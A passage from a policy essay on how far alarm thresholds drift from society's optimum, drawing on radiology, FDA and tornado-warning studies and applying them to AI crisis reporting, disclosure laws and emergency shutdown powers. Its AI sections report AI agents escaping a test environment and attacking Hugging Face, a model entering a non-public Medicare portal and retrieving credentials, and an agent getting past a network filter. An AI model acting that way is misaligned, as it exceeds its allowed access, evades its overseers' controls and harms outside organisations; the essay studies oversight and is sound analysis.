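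Random assignment supplies the missing information. If every radiologist sees the same mix of patients, the same share S of each radiologist's patients must have pneumonia. The rest is subtraction:

correct diagnoses = S − M

unnecessary diagnoses = P − (S − M)

If a radiologist never diagnosed pneumonia, every case would be a miss, so S would equal M. For any other radiologist, S must lie between M and M + P. Chan and colleagues combined these limits across groups of radiologists and narrowed S to between 1.5% and 7.4%. They then fitted a model of how radiologists read images and set thresholds, and estimated S at 5.1%.

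The estimate of S strongly affects the cost ratio. For a hypothetical radiologist who diagnoses 10% of patients and misses pneumonia in 1%, the simple formula gives a cost ratio of 31 if S is 1.5%, 8.2 if S is 5.1%, and 4.9 if S is 7.4%. The finding that radiologists differ in skill holds for any value of S, but the estimates of their cost ratios depend on the model.

According to the model, the average radiologist treats a miss as 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. The ratio is 5.60 at the 10th percentile of radiologists and 7.91 at the 90th, a difference of only 0.3 in log-odds. Differences in skill account for 39% of the variation in diagnoses and 78% of the variation in misses.

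The model also has to account for X-rays that doctors ordered for other reasons, such as a broken rib, and for pneumonia that developed after the first visit. The treating physician helps decide the diagnosis, so the ratio does not describe the radiologist alone. Patients were not assigned to radiologists perfectly at random in every hospital, but the link between more diagnoses and more misses was even stronger in the 44 hospital groups where patients' ages were evenly spread across radiologists.

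The 6.71 does not measure the gap, because that would require weighing untreated pneumonia against needless antibiotics from society's point of view, including the antibiotic resistance that harms other patients.

### Comparing a rule with society's optimum

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, instead used society's costs to calculate how strict the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should be when it judges clinical trials. Here the danger is that a drug doesn't work and has side effects, and the alarm is a refusal to approve it. A miss is approving an ineffective drug, and a false alarm is refusing an effective one.

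The standard test accepts a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass. This significance level is the rate of misses the agency tolerates, and raising it means fewer drugs are refused. Isakov and colleagues estimate that the best level is 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By these estimates, the standard test rejects far too many pancreatic cancer drugs and slightly too few prostate cancer drugs.

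*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version of the study, gave single figures of 27.9% and 1.2%. It used data on how much harm each disease does in the United States to estimate the harm of leaving patients without an effective drug, and weighed this against the harm from side effects. It counted both patients in the trial and those who might take the drug afterwards, then looked for the trial size and significance level with the lowest expected harm. The best level was 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure, so the standard test also looks too strict for some serious diseases other than cancer.

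These results can be converted roughly into threshold gaps. In a trial of conventional size, which detects an effective drug 80% of the time (d′ = 2.8), the gap would be between −3.5 and −3.8 for pancreatic cancer and between 0.6 and 0.8 for prostate cancer. The conversion is rough because the best design would also use a different trial size.

Montazerhodjat and Lo point out that the method can also be run in reverse, to find how bad wrong approvals would have to be, relative to wrong refusals, to justify the FDA's standard. If half of the drugs that reach such a trial work, a significance level of 2.5% is best when approving an ineffective drug is 4.8 times as bad as refusing an effective one. That ratio might be reasonable for a mild illness, but patients with advanced pancreatic cancer have little to lose by trying a drug that may not work.

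A gap of this kind need not come from blame. The 2.5% level is a convention, which Montazerhodjat and Lo say medicine adopted from other industries, particularly manufacturing. Any single level for all diseases will be too strict for some and too lenient for others, even if nobody at the agency fears for their career. Fear of blame might help explain why the FDA keeps a strict standard for dying patients, since people injured by an approved drug are easier to identify than people a rejected drug would have saved. But that fear would presumably make officials too strict about prostate cancer drugs as well, and Montazerhodjat and Lo find that the standard for those drugs is too lenient.

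The optimum also depends on contestable assumptions. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume, as a worst case, that every ineffective drug has side effects. If many ineffective drugs were harmless, approving them would do less harm and the optimal significance level would be higher. FDA officials also consider how severe the disease is and what other treatments exist, so the agency's actual threshold is not simply 2.5%. The FDA has four faster routes for drugs that treat serious conditions, but Montazerhodjat and Lo found nothing in the published descriptions to suggest that these use a different significance level.

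### Asking patients about the costs

Later studies replaced the disease data with patients' preferences. *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) used a survey in which people with heart failure chose between imaginary devices. The devices differed in their risks of death and complications, how many extra years of life they offered, and how active patients could be in those years. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much patients would lose if a regulator approved a useless device or rejected a good one.

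For a trial with 600 patients in each group, the best significance level was 3.2%. This converts to a gap of about −0.3, and the conversion is more exact because the trial size is fixed. For more risk-averse patients or riskier devices, the best level could fall below 2.5%. The standard test is therefore close to what these patients would want, and the large gap for pancreatic cancer should not be taken as typical.

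Chaudhuri and colleagues list similar studies of devices for weight loss, Parkinson's disease and kidney dialysis. Device manufacturers and the FDA paid for the heart failure study, and several of its authors worked for them. Manufacturers would generally gain from a more lenient standard, but the result gives little support for one. The method counts only patients' gains and losses, so it leaves out costs to insurers and taxpayers.

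### How one agency's threshold moved

A comparison at one point in time cannot show what makes a threshold move. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, followed American tornado warnings from 1986 to 2016 and separated changes in the threshold from changes in d′. The National Weather Service has official goals for how many tornadoes it detects, how many of its warnings are false and how much notice it gives. Brooks and Correia chose to study the agency as a whole, rather than individual forecasters and cases, to find out what it valued in practice.

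The share of tornadoes that forecasters warned of in advance rose from 26% in 1986 to 72% in 2003. Better evidence explains part of this rise. d′ increased in the early 1990s, probably because of new Doppler radar, and again in the early 2000s. But in the late 1990s, d′ stayed about the same while both hits and false alarms became more common, which is what a lower threshold would produce.

In 2012 the threshold moved the other way. Forecasters warned of 66% of tornadoes in advance, on average, between 2008 and 2011, but 51% between 2013 and 2016. The share of warnings that were false also fell, and d′ hardly changed. Forecasters seem to have recognised tornadoes about as well as before, but required stronger evidence to issue a warning.

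The figures allow a rough estimate of the shift. Brooks and Correia assume that 10% of the situations in which forecasters seriously consider a warning produce a tornado, and about 75% of warnings were false before the change. On these figures, the threshold rose by about 0.5 in log-odds, as if forecasters had gone from treating a miss as about 7 times as bad as a false alarm to treating it as between 4 and 5 times as bad. In 2012 the agency also cut the usual warning from 45 to 30 minutes. This probably reduced the number of tornadoes that fell within a warning, so the threshold may have moved less than this estimate.

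Brooks and Correia link the change to calls for fewer false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011, especially the one that struck Joplin, Missouri. As evidence, they note that the record of severe thunderstorm warnings, which did not face the same pressure, hardly changed in 2012. More difficult storms are an unlikely explanation, because they should have produced more false alarms as well as more misses.

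Forecasters warned less readily after a deadly season, apparently because critics concentrated on false alarms. If they had mainly feared blame for deaths, they would probably have warned more readily. Thresholds may therefore depend less on how serious an error was than on which error people complain about. But the evidence does not show that forecasters feared for their own careers. The change appeared across the country within a year, which looks more like a shared policy than thousands of private calculations. Forecasters may also have believed that false alarms lead to deaths by eroding trust, in which case they were responding to a harm to society.

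It is uncertain whether the new threshold was better. Brooks and Correia knew of no estimate of how much harm each kind of error does. Simmons and Sutter had earlier found that a slightly higher threshold would have left casualties about the same, which is mildly encouraging, but their data end in 2004. The fall in advance warnings was concentrated among weak tornadoes, which would limit the harm. When forecasters warned in advance, the average notice also shrank, from 18.8 minutes in the years up to 2011 to 15.6 minutes afterwards.

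### Objections to the tornado method

Glahn (2005), responding to an earlier analysis by Brooks using the same method, pointed out that nobody knows how often forecasters correctly decide not to warn. Counting every quiet day without a warning would make the errors seem negligible. Brooks had therefore left out the easy cases and assumed that one in ten of the difficult ones produced a tornado. Glahn objected that Brooks had not defined a difficult case. If better radar made some of these cases easy, the base rate of tornadoes among the rest would change, which could look like a change in the threshold.

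The objection affects the size of the 2012 shift more than its direction. The estimated rise in the threshold would be 0.7 with a base rate of 5% instead of 10%, and 0.2 with a base rate of 20%. Brooks and Correia consider both alternatives unlikely. They also plotted the record using only hits, misses and false alarms, which avoids counting correct silences, and found the same pattern.

Glahn also suggests that staff probably search harder for signs of a tornado where they have issued a warning. In thinly populated areas, a tornado that nobody warned of may also go unrecorded, so the official record could show too few misses. This bias is the reverse of the one in the X-ray study, where the truth became known only when doctors had not raised an alarm.

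Official measures can mislead as well. Until 2007 the Weather Service counted a tornado without an advance warning as having a lead time of zero. The average lead time calculated this way rose from about 5 minutes in 1986 to more than 12 in 2003. Brooks and Correia found that the average rose because forecasters were warning of more tornadoes, and that the notice people received when there was an advance warning had barely changed.

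### Which studies measure a gap from personal costs?

None of these studies both measures the whole threshold gap and shows how much of it comes from personal costs. The table includes two studies from earlier sections that did examine personal costs.

| Study | What it measures | Comparison with society's optimum | Link to personal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herzog | Cost ratio | None | None |
| Mumpower and McClelland | Cost ratio | None | None |
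| Chan and colleagues | Cost ratio and skill | None | None |
| Isakov and colleagues | Best significance level | Yes | None |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | Best significance level | Yes, using patients' preferences | None |
| Brooks and Correia | Change in threshold | None | Possible, through public criticism |
| Leaver | Change in the number of rate reviews | Indirect, through household bills | Yes, through length of term |
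| Frakes and Gruber | Change in spending and tests | Indirect, through patients' health | Yes, through the right to sue |

The last two studies suggest a way around the need for society's ratio. Suppose that two groups of officials face the same danger with the same evidence, but only one group can be punished for a miss. Society's optimum is the same for both groups, so it cancels out when their thresholds are compared:

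gap with the penalty − gap without it = ln(implied ratio without it / implied ratio with it)

The difference shows how much the penalty adds to the gap, even if nobody knows how large the whole gap is. The rough estimate of 0.3 for doctors whom patients can sue, based on the military hospitals, is one such figure, with a negative sign because lawsuits made the doctors test more readily. It covers only the effect of the right to sue. Doctors in both kinds of hospital also worry about their reputations and careers, and the comparison cannot detect any effect these worries have on both groups equally.

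## Who would raise the alarm in an AI crisis, and what would each error cost them?

Before a government can act on a dangerous AI system, a warning normally has to pass through several people. A staff member or an outside evaluator sees the evidence first. A company executive then decides whether to pause the system or tell the authorities, an official decides whether to escalate, and a head of government may have to decide whether to declare an emergency. Any of them can stop the warning. If each of the four passes on or acts on 80% of the real dangers that reach them, only 41% of the dangers that reach the first person lead to action by the head of government.

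The table gives the predicted sign of each person's threshold gap, based on the models and cases in other fields. Nobody has measured either cost ratio for these decision-makers.

| Decision-maker | Available alarm | Personal cost of a miss | Personal cost of a false alarm | Who bears the other losses | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff member | Warn managers or the board, or go public | Small, since the employer takes most of the blame | Standing at work, or the job itself after a public warning | Miss: the public. False alarm: the employer | Near zero for internal warnings, positive for public ones |
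| Outside evaluator | Report to the company, or publish | Reputation | Future access to models | Miss: the public. False alarm: the company | Positive where the company controls access |
| Company executive | Notify victims, authorities or police, or pause a system | Lawsuits and hearings, mostly against the company | Lost time and sales | Miss: the public. False alarm: customers and users | Positive for the company's own incidents, negative for reports about users |
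| Regulator or security official | Investigate, escalate or seek a shutdown | Blame, shared with the company and other agencies | Superiors' displeasure | Miss: the public. False alarm: AI companies and their customers | Positive where superiors oppose slowing AI |
| Head of government | Declare an emergency | At most, office and reputation | Blame for economic damage | Both: the public | Positive for the largest dangers, because sanctions are capped |

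### Why the predictions differ

Staff usually risk little by telling a manager about a problem. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, which relays a Reuters investigation from November 2026, reports that OpenAI staff raised security concerns for years. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that these concerns reached executives and the board. This fits a gap near zero for internal warnings. However, the concerns were about matters such as overly wide access to internal documents, and the story would not include employees who noticed a problem and kept quiet.

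An employee loses more by warning the public. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of racing towards systems they professed to fear. Sanger and Volz report in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, dismissed the warnings as a media operation "designed to scare the public". Coxon gave up a job to speak freely, and few employees would do that on weak evidence.

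Outside evaluators depend on the companies they examine for access. In November OpenAI announced a pilot programme that gives four research organisations access to its experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. According to Inc. Russia, one of them, Apollo Research, may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI may withhold material for security or commercial reasons. An evaluator might raise its alarm threshold for fear that too many alarms would jeopardise the next agreement. But it can also build a reputation by finding a danger that the company overlooked, which would lower the threshold. Restricted access also weakens the evidence, so evaluators could miss dangers even with perfect incentives.

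For executives, the prediction depends on whose behaviour the alarm concerns. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school mass shooting, accusing the company of failing to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*. The victims are identifiable, and the chat records show what the company could have known. A needless report to the police mainly harms the user and wastes police time. These conditions make officials raise the alarm too readily, so AI companies may start to report too many users.

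When a company's own AI system breaks into someone else's computers during a test, the company may be the only one that knows, and outsiders seldom find out if it stays silent. Reporting the break-in invites lawsuits and hearings, even when the alarm is correct. Executives who might report a user too readily could therefore wait too long to report an incident of their own.

### How long did companies take to report?

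In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company had missed and failed to act on several warning signs in the preceding weeks. A missed sign points to poor detection, but a sign that someone saw and ignored could mean that the alarm threshold was too high. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

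The breach of an Australian government website allows a clearer separation. On 18 June an experimental OpenAI model was researching public spending on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that when the model had trouble finding the figures, it got into a non-public part of the statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. It ran commands there and retrieved internal files and credentials, but OpenAI has found no evidence that it accessed anyone's medical records.

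OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August, when it reviewed earlier tests after the Hugging Face attack. It told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The total delay was 84 days, but OpenAI did not know about the breach for about the first 58, so only the last 26 or so could reflect a decision to wait.

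Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained those days to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that its response "was not good enough". He now thought it better to inform people "even with partial information".

Waiting for more facts can be sensible before ordering an evacuation, but it is harder to justify before sending an email. Suppose a mistaken notification costs an agency $5,000 in staff time, and leaving it unaware of a real breach costs $500,000 on average. Society's threshold for notifying the agency is then about a 1% chance that the breach is real. By mid-August OpenAI already knew that its model had been inside the portal, and was uncertain mainly about how serious the breach was.

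A positive gap would explain the wait, but so would several other things. Lawyers may have wanted to check the wording. The company was also investigating many other incidents, and it has since notified more than 100 organisations of breaches or similar problems. It says the review covers some 50 petabytes of data and costs over $500,000 a day. The message went to a general address, which suggests that nobody had planned how to warn a foreign government.

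OpenAI's decision to report the breach is evidence that it was not acting purely to protect itself. Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach otherwise, so silence would probably have gone unnoticed. But outsiders were looking harder after the Hugging Face incident. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that the state's attorney general opened a formal investigation in September. Executives might reasonably have expected questions about other incidents.

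Anthropic was also slow to go public. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, at least three months earlier, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). This does not show that Anthropic was slower than OpenAI, because announcing a breach publicly is a different step from telling the victim, and a company cannot disclose a breach it has not yet found. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian inquiry that the company would now notify the authorities within days.

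A Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, says that OpenAI and other AI companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Companies that admit an incident only after outsiders find it have probably kept quiet about others. But a company that monitors its agents badly would also disclose incidents late, without hiding anything.

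*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that on 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a process for staff to report safety problems internally. OpenAI also promised to lower its threshold for disclosure, publishing a framework under which it would lean towards disclosure "even when significance is uncertain". Like the tornado forecasters after 2011, OpenAI moved away from the error its critics complained about, although in this case the critics wanted more warnings.

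### Two early alarms

OpenAI has also raised the alarm before it was sure of the danger. On 7 August it said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had critical cyber capabilities, the most dangerous level in its own safety rules. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the critical level.

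A company that warns when it merely cannot rule out a danger is using a low threshold, which contradicts the simple prediction that executives always warn too late. But the warning may have done OpenAI little harm. Saying that a new model might be dangerously good at hacking also tells customers that it is powerful, and OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. Its safety rules gave it another reason to speak, since a company that has published a threshold looks careless if it is later found to have crossed it without saying so. Legal advisers might also recommend such a statement, to have a warning on record.

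The pause that OpenAI announced in September was more expensive. The company stopped training and evaluation involving tool use for its most capable models, and said it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards. News reports differ about the cause. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes an agent that got past a network filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) links the pause to incidents over the summer.

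By then another breakout would have been easy to notice and hard to blame on anyone else. To use invented percentages, if the chance that a miss would become visible had risen from 10% in June to 90% in September, the executives' personal cost ratio would have risen ninefold and their gap would have fallen by 2.2, even if the danger had stayed the same. A few public incidents could therefore change executives' decisions quickly.

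A change in beliefs would explain the pause equally well. After the summer, OpenAI had much better reason to think its agents could escape, so executives with perfect incentives would also have become more cautious. Commercial motives could matter too, because customers may avoid a supplier whose systems attack other organisations.

### Legal duties to report

Reporting laws could narrow a positive gap by adding a penalty for silence. The main rules in California, New York and the European Union differ a good deal in how quickly companies must report and how large the penalties can be.

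| Law | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum penalty | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | Large developers of frontier models |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Large developers of frontier models |
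| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU's voluntary code of practice turns "without undue delay" into deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

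All three laws penalise companies for failing to report, but not for honest reports that turn out to be false alarms. They do restrict misleading statements. SB 53, for example, prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. It also forbids companies to retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic threat to the authorities, if the staff have reasonable cause to believe it exists. On paper, this reduces what staff lose by raising a false alarm.

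The larger these penalties are, the more they change a company's incentives. Suppose a company with a turnover of $20 billion expects to lose $100 million from a miss and $20 million from a false alarm, before any fine for failing to report. If a miss also brings a 10% chance of the maximum fine, SB 53's maximum of $1 million for a single violation adds $100,000 to the expected loss from a miss and reduces the gap by 0.001. The EU's maximum, $600 million for this company, adds $60 million and reduces the gap by 0.47. OpenAI spends about $1 million, the SB 53 maximum, every two days on its review of past incidents.

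The fines also fall on companies rather than on the people who make the decisions. An executive may still lose a bonus or a job over a fine, but that depends on the employer. The bad publicity from violating SB 53 could matter more than the fines.

SB 53's 15-day deadline also applies only to critical safety incidents, which are mainly those in which someone dies or is injured, a catastrophic risk causes harm, or a model deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that shows an increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI took more than 15 days to report the Medicare breach, but the breach, as the company describes it, probably does not qualify. The deadline runs from discovery, so a company that monitors its models less closely has fewer incidents to report. Australia had no mandatory reporting for such incidents, though its government is considering it, and OpenAI and Anthropic both told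 the inquiry they would welcome it.

Companies can face larger costs under older laws. On 16 November Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint seeks civil penalties and court orders requiring the company to change how it tests its models. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company had identified.

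The lawsuit gives AI companies reasons both to disclose safety failures and to stay silent about them. One of the most damaging facts in the complaint is OpenAI's own admission to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A cautious lawyer might conclude that such admissions are dangerous. But the complaint also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling investigators and answering them with "self-serving blog posts", so silence is legally risky too.

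A proposal in Congress could make this tension worse. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that an updated bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require broader incident reporting and add civil penalties for near misses. If companies had to pay for the near miss itself, each honest report would cost them money. Penalizing only the failure to report one would instead encourage companies to report.

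### Escalating against the president's wishes

American federal officials who want to escalate a warning about AI may have to contradict the president, which carries a personal risk not set out in any statute. When a reporter asked President Trump in September whether he was concerned that AI could lead to human extinction, he replied, "No, I don't have any." He was concerned instead that the United States might lose the AI race to China.

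Michael Garcia, a senior policy official at the US cybersecurity agency until June 2026, told Sanger and Volz that there was "a fear of getting ahead of the president". He said technology executives had called the president to complain about planned policies, which were then changed or dropped. Complaints from electricity companies seem to have influenced the regulators in Leaver's study in a similar way.

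This cost differs from the ordinary penalty for a false alarm because an official may anger the president even by escalating a real danger. The official in the earlier example expected to lose 8 units from a miss and 0.8 from a false alarm, a ratio of 10. If any escalation also loses the official 2 units of presidential favour, the ratio falls to (8 − 2)/(0.8 + 2), or 2.1, which adds 1.5 to the gap. If that loss were 8 units or more, the official would do best never to escalate, whatever the evidence.

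Garcia's account supports the prediction of a positive gap, but he is one former official, and he described reluctance to propose policies rather than a specific warning that someone suppressed. Officials may also agree with the president. Some computer scientists think the warnings are exaggerated, and an official who shares that view would stay quiet even without fearing for their career. Trump's position could also reflect his beliefs about the danger, a judgement that losing to China would be worse, or concern that a slowdown would hurt him politically.

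Although California's officials do not need the president's favour, their state depends on the AI industry. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites an August report that California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital during 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. This gives state officials a reason to tolerate risk, yet Bonta sued OpenAI.

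Governor Gavin Newsom also changed course. In 2024 he vetoed a bill that included an AI "kill switch", but in September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules that revived the idea (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Both officials acted after the Hugging Face attack became international news, so their actions show that officials will confront an important industry after a visible miss, but not that they would do so on early and ambiguous evidence.

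### Who should be able to declare an emergency?

On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. His declaration had no legal effect, because under the National Emergencies Act only the president can make one (Gioino 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Sanders wants Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. His bill has not moved since it went to a Senate committee in September, but Democrats won both chambers in November, and he plans to reintroduce it in January.

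A politician who cannot order a shutdown loses little by calling for one too early. The call doesn't halt any work, so nobody can blame the politician for the losses a shutdown would cause, and if a disaster follows, the warning is on record. The predicted gap between such a politician's alarm threshold and society's optimum is therefore negative. Sanders may be right about the danger, but his willingness to declare an emergency is weak evidence of how a president, who would have to answer for the consequences, would respond to the same facts.

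The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, responded in December that declaring an emergency now could be a "boy who cried wolf" moment that made people less willing to listen in a real emergency. It also argued that precaution would sacrifice the benefits of AI, which already helps people respond to natural disasters and identify hazards at work. It cited fear of the Y2K computer bug as an earlier example of alarm over technology. Y2K is a weak example because companies and governments spent years repairing their software before 2000, and a correct alarm can look false when precautions prevent the harm.

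Evidence from tornado warnings suggests that false alarms can reduce trust, though most people keep responding. Warnings about AI may erode trust differently, because people may grow tired of them. A tornado warning expires within an hour and everyone can see whether a tornado came, whereas a warning of catastrophe at some unspecified time is hard to disprove. An emergency declaration that shut down a popular service and then proved mistaken would probably damage trust more than a speech would.

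In an October article for the Cato Institute, Kevin Frazier accepted that governors might need emergency powers over AI but wanted limits in place beforehand. He noted that many state laws define a disaster broadly enough to cover any man-made threat, and let a governor suspend regulations or commandeer property once an emergency begins. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several states restricted such powers only after governors had used them. Frazier proposed that a declaration rest on objective, verifiable findings, possibly from a technical body independent of the company involved. A company's internal warning alone would not be enough. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period such as 14 days.

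Others think the greater problem is that nobody could act in time. An April 2026 opinion column in The Progressive complained that Californian companies had 15 days to report an AI catastrophe, and that no government body had the power to do anything about it. The column called for legal authority, established in advance, to shut down a dangerous system as soon as a crisis began.

The two sides disagree less about speed than this suggests, since Frazier says his limits would not stop a governor from responding in the first hours. Their larger disagreement is over how much evidence to require. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, Vice President Dick Cheney argued that the government had to act on even a 1% chance that terrorists would obtain a nuclear weapon. Under the rule for minimising loss, a 1% threshold is right if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. An AI catastrophe could easily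 be that much worse than a mistaken shutdown, but the ratio should count only the harm a shutdown would prevent. If copies of a dangerous model were already running beyond anyone's control, shutting down the original might prevent very little harm.

Frazier's time limit is a reason to act on weaker evidence, because a declaration that ends after 14 days does less harm if it proves mistaken. His strict trigger, however, requires an independent finding, which sets a higher standard of evidence and takes time. That could be worthwhile if the independent body had good access to the system, because its findings would reduce both kinds of error. But a body with no more access than Apollo Research might have to wait for the company to share what it knew.

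False alarms would also do less harm if responses were more gradual. In *From Crisis to Control*, Neilon (2024) described a plan in which companies agree in advance on triggers, such as unusual patterns of use, and on a response to each. They could block particular users or disable one capability, and would shut down the whole model only as a last resort. Neilon found that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the time lacked clear plans for incidents after release.

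On 16 November California's Government Operations Agency recommended that state officials be able to halt an AI model immediately if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that developers could challenge an order in court, and that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. The recommendations are not binding, and the state does not yet have this power. According to Bureau of AI, the governor-elect has said he will work with the legislature from January to put the recommendations into effect, but neither California's proposal nor a similar one in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, specifies what evidence would count.

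The proposal would also affect the personal consequences for whoever signs the order. The state's Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate every shutdown, which would expose most false alarms. The published outline mentions no similar investigation when an official considers a shutdown and decides against it. Unless the legislature adds one, an official who stays silent would have to explain that decision only if the danger proved real and someone found out.

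## How could the gap be estimated for an AI crisis trigger?

Before a crisis, a government could use surveys and exercises to estimate society's cost ratio and the official's for an AI crisis trigger. Suppose a rule obliges a duty officer to convene senior officials within 24 hours of a credible report that AI agents have breached an outside system, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026. The officer has to decide how probable a serious danger must be before a report counts as credible. The estimate takes four steps. The costs, probabilities and survey answers in the example are invented to show the arithmetic.

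### Step 1: Define the action and the loss it would avert

The cost of each error depends on the action the alarm triggers, so the analyst has to start by comparing one action with its alternative. Here, officials can meet now or wait for confirmation and meet a few days later. A meeting can't undo a breach, so a miss costs only the losses that meeting sooner would have averted, for example by warning other targets. If a serious breach costs society $2 billion and an early meeting averts 5% of that, a miss costs $100 million. A needless meeting costs $200,000 in staff time and postponed work. The social cost ratio is therefore 500, and society's threshold is a probability of 1 in 501, or about 0.2%.

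The analyst also has to define a real danger, which here means a breach that senior officials could still do something about. If the company has already contained the breach, the meeting is needless.

Existing definitions don't fit this trigger well. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, held its first exercise on AI incidents. SecurityWeek reports that it covered events that "actually or imminently jeopardize" an AI system, other systems that the AI enables or creates, or the information stored on these systems. This definition usefully includes imminent harm, but it doesn't clearly cover a break-in by AI agents at an unrelated company.

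Other definitions apply too late. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that most reporting duties under the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 begin only once harm has occurred. Requiring confirmed harm before convening would in effect set the threshold close to 100%, and a meeting held then might avert very little. Gomez and colleagues propose immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm, if a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, someone steals a model's weights, or a developer loses control of its system. They borrow the idea from the World Health Organization, whose rules require countries to report any case of smallpox.

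### Step 2: Estimate society's cost ratio

People who respond to cyberattacks could give a low and a high estimate of the loss that an early meeting would avert, and the agencies that would attend could do the same for the cost of a needless meeting. Suppose they estimate the loss at $20 million to $500 million and the cost at $100,000 to $400,000. The ratio of loss to cost then ranges from 50 (the lowest loss divided by the highest cost) to 5,000 (the highest loss divided by the lowest cost). The earlier figure of 500 is the midpoint of this range on a logarithmic scale.

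Experts have no special authority over how to weigh a death or a leaked medical record against money, so a panel of citizens could set those weights. The panel could also check the result by naming the largest number of needless meetings it would accept to catch one serious breach in time, since that number is the social cost ratio.

However, a panel's answers may mean less than they seem to. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) tested how people value warnings with different error rates. Their 207 participants, mostly students at the University of Arkansas, each started with $25. A computer drew a ball for each participant, who lost $20 if it was black unless they had paid $5 for protection. Participants knew the chance of a black ball and could buy a hint about its colour from a group of cartoon gremlins. Some gremlins told the truth, some always said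 "black" and some always said "white", so the mix determined how often the hint was a false alarm or a miss.

A miss cost $15 more than buying protection would have, and a false alarm cost $5, so the true cost ratio was 3 throughout. But the two error rates should have had different effects on the price people would pay for a hint, because a false alarm can happen only when the ball is white and a miss only when it is black. The table shows how much the value of a hint falls for someone who maximises expected earnings and finds the hint worth buying.

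| Chance of a black ball | Fall in value if the false-alarm rate rises by 10 points | Fall in value if the miss rate rises by 10 points | Cost ratio implied by equal reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 cents | 15 cents | 9 |
| 20% | 40 cents | 30 cents | 4 |
| 30% | 35 cents | 45 cents | 2.3 |
| 50% | 25 cents | 75 cents | 1 |

Participants reacted almost equally to the two error rates, whatever the chance of a black ball. Ugarov and colleagues considered several explanations, including attitudes to risk, and concluded that many participants did not distinguish between the two errors. When asked to explain their choices, 70 of 206 participants mentioned how many dishonest gremlins there were, or whether there were any.

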